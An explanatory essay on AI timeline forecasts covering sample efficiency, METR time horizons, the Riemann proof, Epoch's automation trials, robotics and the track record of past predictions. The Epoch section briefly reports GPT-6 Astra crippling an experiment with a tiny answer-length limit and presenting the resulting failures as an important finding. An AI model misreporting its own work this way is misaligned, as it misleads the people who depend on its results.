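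Large models are much better at transfer. In Chollet's two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two ordinary people solved each task, of the two to ten who tried it. People can therefore solve the tasks, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily get them all right.

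These results suggest that a model trained on an enormous amount of data can form concepts that it then applies after seeing a handful of examples, but training on the amount a child gets has not yet produced this ability. Patel, who is less impressed by the transfer, thinks AI has improved mainly because companies have expanded the range of what it practises, and he sees little evidence that its basic efficiency has risen. He notes that data companies advertise for specialists who can convert old documents into polished Word files. If concepts transferred as well as they do in people, a model that could write software would hardly need hundreds of experts to teach it this task.

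Some of this inefficiency comes from the way models practise. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce a very long chain of reasoning and then be told only whether its final answer was right, whereas a human teacher would point to the step that went wrong. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that for the longest chains the model gains less than one bit of information (the answer to a single yes-or-no question) per 10,000 tokens it produces.

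### LeCun's and Sutton's alternatives

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They think the AI field has put too much faith in language models, but disagree about what should replace those models.

LeCun thinks a machine has to learn how the world works mainly by observing it, as infants and animals do. He argues that text leaves out most of what they learn, and that predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody could foresee, such as how the leaves on a tree will move. He proposes training a network to predict a simplified description of what comes next, then using those predictions to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that pursues this approach.

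The best evidence for his view comes from V-JEPA 2, a system that Meta released in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. It could then control arms in laboratories it had no data from, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. The 62 hours seem close to what a person might need, but the internet video is more than ten times as long as the roughly 100,000 hours a person is awake by the age of eighteen.

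Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say without having any goal of their own in the outside world, so nothing that happens after a model produces an output can show that the output was wrong. He thinks animals learn throughout their lives by acting and seeing what follows, so a proper learning system would have no separate training phase. He said that if we understood how a squirrel learns, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

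Developers have moved somewhat closer to the approach he favours by having models practise on tasks and learn from the results. But models still begin by imitating text, and developers normally stop updating the network before release, which are the two features he objects to most. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 challenge the stronger version of his argument, because a system that started from human text explored new games, noticed when its guesses were wrong and corrected them. The results don't challenge his point about lasting change, since playing the games did not change Astra's weights.

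### Whether machines need to learn in the human way

A machine can match what people do by using different methods. When ARC Prize studied Astra's notes, it found a compact algebra that the model had invented to record where objects were and which moves to make. In a separate setup that allowed programming, Astra wrote software for each game, including a maze solver and a program to predict where the patrols would go. Few people would play like that. In language, Wilcox (2025) reports that BabyLM models can learn robust generalisations from a human amount of text, but not yet by means that are plausible for a human mind.

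Even AI's greater need for data may not matter for many jobs. In his June 2026 essay, Patel imagines a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who would die long before finishing. A company can afford to train a model that way because it does so once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. According to the LessWrong post, even if AI always needed a hundred times as much data as people, human workers would keep an advantage only where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model or supply the right examples in a prompt.

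Patel thought in June that such work was common. He was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026, because he thought even programmers often face problems unlike anything in the training data. By November, when he shortened his forecast, he thought automated researchers could solve the learning problem themselves.

The Dartmouth question is harder to satisfy because it is about learning itself. A machine that becomes a good nurse after studying millions of cases has matched a nurse's skill, but not a nurse's ability to learn from a few hundred patients. The machine needn't work like a brain, but it would have to learn from about as little experience as a person and remember what it learned. Astra has met the first condition in small games. A system would meet both if it learned from that little experience in a hospital or an office and was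 still better at the job a year later.

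## Whether skill in code and mathematics carries over to other work

A computer can tell at once whether a player has won a small game, which makes it much easier to train AI for the game than for work in a hospital or an office. Computers can also run a program against its tests, or check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. AI made its most striking progress of 2025 and 2026 on tasks like these. Forecasters disagree about how far that progress will spread to work that is harder to check.

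Automatic checking makes practice cheap. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn from a million scored attempts at a task. If a computer can score each attempt for a tenth of a cent, the scoring costs $1,000. If an expert paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes per attempt, the scoring costs $10 million. For some work, such as choosing a research topic, even the expert may not know for years whether the choice was good.

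People with long timelines therefore tend to see code and mathematics as special cases, while people with short timelines think the same method works on any task that can be scored. They expect AI companies to find ways to score much other work, including AI research.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Nobody could prove this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations behind Lean and its library of known results endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In *The fallout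 from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates says he thinks people will remember this as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans at arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

Claude worked with Levent Alpöge, who describes the collaboration in a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in part in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge was trying to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. He writes that Claude then made a series of suggestions that left him in awe, and that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline covers about six weeks.

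An attempt a few months earlier gives some idea of what Claude could do with less help. A member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis implies that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic reports that Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Alpöge's guidance may not explain the whole difference between the two attempts, because OpenAI had announced a relevant result in October and Anthropic's models may also have improved.

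Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that we can infer much from it about AI's ability in other work. He argues that AGI wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. Claude also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which at least hundreds of people had built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, which led to little outside chess.

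Marcus's point about the tools is strong, but the comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers questions about law. The need for guidance, as of autumn 2026, may also be temporary.

Some mathematical results are even easier to check, and can be verified overnight, whereas nobody could find out that quickly whether a new school curriculum works. In July 2026 Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about systems of polynomial formulas. A counterexample is a particular set of formulas, so anyone with algebra software can confirm it. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Alpöge announced it on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke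 up in London the next morning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, draws a more alarming conclusion from the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. This claim is limited to work with a definite test, so how much it matters for timelines depends on how much of AI research has one.

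Skill carries over imperfectly even between mathematics and programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, bad at software engineering, although it came first overall on GDPx, a test of eleven professional and technical fields.

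### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses an AI's skill as a length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The AI may finish much faster, so a horizon of a week doesn't mean that it works for a week. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method, which works roughly like this:

1. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and times skilled people doing them. Where it has no timings, it estimates how long a person would need.
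2. An AI model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is: chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

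For a model with *h* = 12 hours and *b* = 1, the curve gives these results:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of twelve hours and an 80% horizon of three hours for this model. Headlines that give only the twelve-hour figure can make the model sound more dependable than it is.

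The 50% horizon has grown enormously since 2019:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, in early 2025, was a doubling every seven months. The length would roughly triple each year at the earlier rate but grow tenfold at the newer one, from a week in late 2026 to ten weeks a year later and about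 two years of work by late 2028.

### What the trend leaves out

The measurements are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than twelve times the bottom, about as much as the horizon grows in thirteen months at the current rate. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help METR tell strong models apart, but METR only estimated how long people would need for them.

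Equal steps on the graph also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. It found that tasks taking a person half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily on either side of that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but it doesn't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the best models had already passed half an hour by then.

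METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and a result that METR can score, and this is the most serious limitation for a forecast of humanlike AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time horizon measure to other areas, using rougher data. In mid-2025 the best models had horizons of an hour or more on many tests of reasoning and coding, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

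Models have become much better at using computers since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about seven percentage points higher on OSWorld 2.0 than GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. This shows that a weak area can catch up quickly, but skill at programming may not have carried over by itself, because companies also train their models to use computers, where a program can often check whether the right file or calendar entry exists at the end.

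If every new field needs its own practice tasks, AI will spread through the economy more slowly than if general skill carries over. Kan and colleagues needed 14 outside data suppliers for just the 206 tasks in GDPx, and they deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect AI to matter less.

### Work that calls for judgement

METR's November update also included tasks without a simple right answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review). Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said much more work of this kind was needed.

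The failure at designing tests counts against the view that AI will soon take over AI research, because deciding what to measure is part of a researcher's job. Yudkowsky's argument covers only things that somebody can already test. AI could still speed up research considerably if people kept designing the tests.

Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving models its own employees' work. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

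The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, even though it had many examples to learn from, while Epoch's designer drew a clean and simple one. A new employee would probably pick up the style from those examples, so the cluttered chart is partly a failure of learning.

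In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its general index of AI ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, but they are closer to a real job than most tests with an answer key.

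A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is two thirds of the way to doing the work. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and that a model's success at one doesn't affect its success at the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model could improve for a long time while producing hardly any finished work, then take over many tasks in quick succession. Epoch already uses AI for one task, making basic charts, and has dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. In February, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, AI had failed every task he gave it.

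Freelance work showed an even wider gap in 2025. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article pointed to the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best AI agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. About 46% of the failures involved poor quality, and about 36% involved incomplete or badly put together work. The models were from GPT-5's generation, so the 2.5% figure is a baseline for measuring later progress and probably understates what AI can do now.

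Some evidence also suggests that skill spreads beyond code and proofs. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game requires planning ahead under uncertainty, though it has a clear win or loss at the end. Beren Millidge told Patel that reinforcement learning already produces some real generalisation.

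### Robots and Moravec's paradox

The robots of 2025 fit Moravec's paradox fairly well, because they struggled with chores that people find easy. In that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which AI systems control a simulated robot doing 50 household chores, the winning entry earned 26% of the available credit under scoring that gave credit for partly finished chores. Meta's V-JEPA 2 did better, but only at the simpler job of moving single objects.

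Robots do best when they can repeat one job in one place. Figure, which makes humanlike robots, reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over eleven months at a BMW car factory. In the same month another company, Physical Intelligence, described robots that learned from their own attempts and from people's corrections, which is a small step towards learning on the job. On some of the hardest jobs, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled the work they completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures. These results are about a year old, and robots have probably improved since. But Erdil's forecast about laundry implies that in November 2026 he thought robots couldn't yet fold it as fast as people.

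Practice is slow for a robot. A million attempts at a one-minute task would take one machine almost two years of nonstop work. A hundred machines could do it in a week, but someone would have to buy them, put the objects back after each attempt and decide which attempts had succeeded. Developers can train robots in simulation instead, but skills learned there often work less well with real cloth or wet plates.

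So the record of 2025 and 2026 supports Moravec's observation: AI proved the Riemann hypothesis while housework remained hard. It gives less support to the usual explanation, that machines struggle with whatever evolution had longest to refine. The supply of examples and cheap checks fits the results better:

| Task | Evolution had a long time to refine the skill | Examples or checks are cheap | How AI does |
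|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Yes | Yes | Well |
| Proving theorems | No | Yes | Well |
| Designing a useful test of AI | No | No | Badly |
| Doing household chores | Yes | No | Badly |

Four examples are too few to show which explanation is right, and both may be partly right. Driving suggests that AI can also learn physical skills with enough practice, since Waymo's cars, after an enormous amount of practice, now carry passengers without a driver. If the main obstacle is a lack of practice, developers can overcome it with money and machines, but they may have to do so for one physical skill after another.

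### What each side expects to see next

Both sides expect AI to prove more theorems and complete longer programming tasks, so such progress would do little to settle the argument. Someone with a long timeline would expect progress on judgement and physical work to lag well behind, and employers to hand over small, well-defined tasks one at a time, as Epoch did with its charts. Narayanan expects that no single laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. John Schulman told Patel that people greet each new model as AGI, then find after a month or so that it feels dumb, and that this cycle might continue for more rounds than people expect.

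Someone with a short timeline would expect judgement to improve soon, because AI can't take over research without it. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, METR's staff should start to find AI-designed tests useful within months, and models should meet Epoch's standard on several kinds of work at about the same time. Capable robots could come later, once automated researchers had found better ways to train them, so clumsy robots in 2027 would be weak evidence against this view. The evidence would be much stronger if AI could do ten weeks' worth of programming by the end of 2027 and METR's staff still had no use for the tests it designed.

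## How past predictions of human-level AI have turned out

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years later, in 1997. Simon and Allen Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a well-known open question in algebra.

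Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. Both deadlines passed without anything close to such a machine.

Over-optimism of this kind was common in the field's early decades. But since about 2016, many forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, especially at mathematics and writing.

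### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known study of the whole record is by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

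- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction combined several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for somewhat weaker or stronger AI, he used that date unchanged.

Phrases such as "during this century" required a judgement call. He also classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33, mostly from journalists, writers and amateurs, as non-expert.

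Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two groups' predictions had almost the same spread, and experts often disagreed by fifty years. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and these looked much like the others. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence in the data that expertise helped. They also found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

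Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop reliable judgement at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI has ever seen it arrive. They also thought that progress is much harder to predict when it depends on a new idea than on steady work. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis. They took its age as a sign that it probably wasn't about to be solved, and Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later.

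A forecast's resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The fifteen failed predictions include only those whose dates had passed by 2012, so a 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050 could not be among them. A forecast can also resemble an earlier failure and still be right. An expert who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it would arrive between 2026 and 2035, which many forecasters now find plausible.

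When LessWrong users discussed *How We're Predicting AI*, one objected that expert predictions since the 1970s had been clustering around the mid-twenty-first century, and that non-experts might simply be repeating them. If so, the similarity between the two groups' predictions wouldn't show that the experts knew nothing. Another user replied that the forecasters in the data very rarely cited each other. The first answered that people can influence one another without citations, and could think of only one test, which was to see whether experts still named dates around 2040 once the 2020s and 2030s came.

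The large surveys since then have so far given somewhat later dates: 2061, 2060, 2047 and, in spring 2026, about 2050. The groups surveyed and the questions differed, but the answers don't fit the idea that experts always put human-level AI about twenty years away. The answers could still all be wrong, since forecasts can stay similar because people copy one another.

### Milestones from the surveys

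The surveys of AI researchers allow a more precise check because they include narrow tasks with written descriptions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported forecasts for 32 of these tasks from the 2016 survey, and Grace's team asked about them again in 2022 and 2023. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year of deciding to.

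The table gives the year by which respondents thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached. The essayist Scott Alexander compiled the 2016 and 2022 dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* and, with the help of judges, graded the outcomes up to mid-2023. For most milestones in the 2023 survey, the table shows only that respondents saw at least an even chance of reaching them within ten years.

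| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | 2023 forecast | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | 2022 |
| Write a good history essay for a high-school class | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2023 |
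| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2025 |
| Solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | By 2033 | Apparently not by November 2026 |
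| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Still open |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | Not asked | Not asked | 2040 | Still open |

The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for university students in North America. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. This was about 25 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had expected. It is less clear whether AI has reached the survey's milestone for theorems, which requires a machine to come up with the statement as well as the proof. AI has proved famous conjectures, but people had proposed them.

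Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. That was the longest forecast for any of the 39 tasks, compared with 17 years for wiring a house and 19 for researching and writing a good machine learning paper. The question required the machine to solve the problem "without more input from humans". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't strictly qualify, because Alpöge guided Claude. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 seems a better match. If it counts, the milestone arrived about 24 years early.

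### How well the researchers did

Alexander judged that the 2016 respondents did well. Six milestones had arrived earlier than they expected and six were late. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% confidence range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

Levermore (2023) scored the same forecasts separately. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and judged that ten had happened. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy that averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

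The respondents scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long. But giving each of the 32 milestones a 28% chance, which also adds up to nine, would have scored 0.22. So the researchers seem to have known roughly how much progress to expect, but not much about where it would come. Levermore thinks they knew more about where than this comparison suggests, because their score worsened to 0.31 when he randomly swapped the forecasts between milestones. His method also rounded probabilities down, which made the respondents look less accurate than they were. He judged that AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

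The 2022 respondents did much worse, although they knew six more years of results. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so early. Several had already happened when the respondents made their predictions. For example, a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but the typical respondent in 2022 expected this milestone in 2027.

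Respondents may have been confused because the list of future milestones included ones that AI had already reached, but that can't explain all of the errors. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that people without a worked-out forecast choose a wait based on how hard the task sounds: a few years if it sounds easy, five to ten if harder, and about fifty if very hard. Someone who gave the same wait in 2016 and 2022 would have moved the date by six years, but the median date moved by three. On this account, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because their usual guess for a moderately hard task happened to fit the progress that followed. The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to manage the tasks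 also correlated only very weakly, at 0.1 to 0.2, with the order in which it did.

The grading involves some judgement. For example, Alexander counted the history essay as achieved in 2023, but Levermore, writing in February of that year, did not.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils with six very hard problems. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of them, enough for a gold medal.

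AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In late 2021, Paul Christiano had given about an 8% chance of this happening by the end of 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had given at least 16%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance of it happening by 2025, and the median AI specialist gave 8.6%.

One result can't show that these probabilities were wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But the tournament's participants also forecast AI's scores on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters gave chances of 7% to 20% to results as good as those AI achieved by mid-2025, and the AI specialists gave 21% to 44%. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on all four questions, though these errors aren't independent, since one burst of progress in language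 models could have caused them all. Still, the superforecasters did worse here than the specialists despite having the best general forecasting records, which is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' later dates for human-level AI as the safer choice.

### The time-horizon forecasts of 2026

Three weeks after the LEAP panel's spring 2026 survey opened, METR reported a model with an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours the median expert expected by December. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The general public expected 3 hours, so the model had passed the public's December forecast before the survey closed.

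The experts' forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which was METR's first estimate, from early 2025. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in its November update, it would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 7.5 hours over the same period. The experts seem to have relied on the older estimate.

They may also have started from a figure that was too low. METR warns readers not to treat its published results as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May it listed three recent models it hadn't reported on, including GPT-5.5. Part of the apparent three weeks of progress was probably due to a delay in publishing measurements.

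The panel's longer forecast already looks doubtful. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the horizon doubled every seven months from METR's May figure, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. For the experts' date to be right, growth would have to be much slower than even the old trend.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a post on LessWrong, also predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of AI companies' computing power. METR's November figures still imply roughly tenfold growth a year. Even Cotra, who studies these measurements professionally, thought within about a month that the software engineering forecasts she had made on 14 January 2026 were much too conservative.

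### The predictions made at AI@50

Most of the forecasts from the 2006 Dartmouth conference can't be judged yet. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, the six who chose "within 10 years" were wrong. So were the twelve who expected people to understand the brain's architecture well enough by 2016 to simulate human thought. On the main question, three voters predicted success by 2031 and another fourteen by 2056. Fifty chose "never", a forecast that a machine could disprove but that can't be confirmed by any particular date.

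Most of the speakers either gave 2056 as their date or gave no date. Ray Solomonoff's remark that really smart machines were not that far off looks right in hindsight, but he didn't say how far off they were. Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in about 2031, and elsewhere gave the date as 2029.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment close to the test Alan Turing described. Each judge spent five minutes exchanging text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and then had to say which was the person. A judge who couldn't tell the difference would choose the machine half the time.

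| System | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, not told to play a character | 21% |

By this standard, Kurzweil's prediction came true about six years before his deadline, and the many people in the audience who disagreed with him were wrong. But five minutes is short, and a model passed only when the researchers told it what sort of person to be. Kurzweil accepted a much harder version of the test in 2002, when he made a bet, still open, with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews every contestant for two hours. That gives a judge time to teach a contestant something and see whether it learns, which brings the test much closer to the Dartmouth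 question.

Turing's forecast was too optimistic. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling a computer from a person after five minutes. At a 2014 event in London, the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its mistakes and poor English. Turing was off by about fourteen years if that counts, and by about twenty-five if only the 2025 result does.

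### What narrow milestones say about the general one

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means AI can do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. Even if AI reached the Putnam milestone 26 years earlier than the 2016 survey forecast, that doesn't necessarily move the survey's HLMI date forward by a similar amount. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and AI is expected to master nine of them in five years and the last in thirty. If AI masters the nine after only one year, automating the whole job will still take the full thirty years.

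Early success matters more when it comes on the task that people expected AI to master last. In the 2023 survey, that task was solving a famous mathematical problem, which respondents expected in 2050, three years after HLMI itself. Mathematics is therefore no longer a reason to expect HLMI late, but physical work still is, since robots fold laundry slowly and people still wire houses. The weak correlation in the 2022 forecasts is another reason for caution, because researchers who can't predict the order in which AI will master 32 tasks may not know which of all human tasks it will master last.

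The milestones also aren't a fair sample of what people do. Grace's team needed tasks they could describe in a few sentences and others could later judge, and AI has advanced fastest on work that is easy to check. None of the milestones resembles getting good at a job over several months.

A few of the milestones test learning by limiting how much a machine may practice. In 2016, respondents gave even odds that by 2021 AI would beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after twenty minutes of play, and that by about 2025 it would beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they had. They expected that by 2026 AI would match a human novice at a randomly chosen computer game after less than ten minutes of play. By 2022 they had moved the three dates to 2027, 2032 and 2032. AI had reached none of these milestones by mid-2023. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games in September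 2026 come close to the last one, but those games were small and turn-based, while the survey's wording also covers difficult commercial games.

Levermore cautions that people who are accurate about the next few years may not be accurate about distant events, and he found no evidence either way. Little in the general forecasts can be checked yet. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, but that was the likely outcome even if the forecast was good.

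Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so their forecasts can be checked fairly soon. According to Hadshar, the median estimate was 1% among superforecasters, 3% among all the experts, and 9% among the five AI specialists who answered.

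## How much confidence a forecast of decades can bear

Nobody can yet check a forecast that machines will match people in 2050, but we can ask whether experts usually judge this kind of question well.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts who get things right, such as fire commanders. In 2009 they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled judgement is possible only when the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice to learn them.

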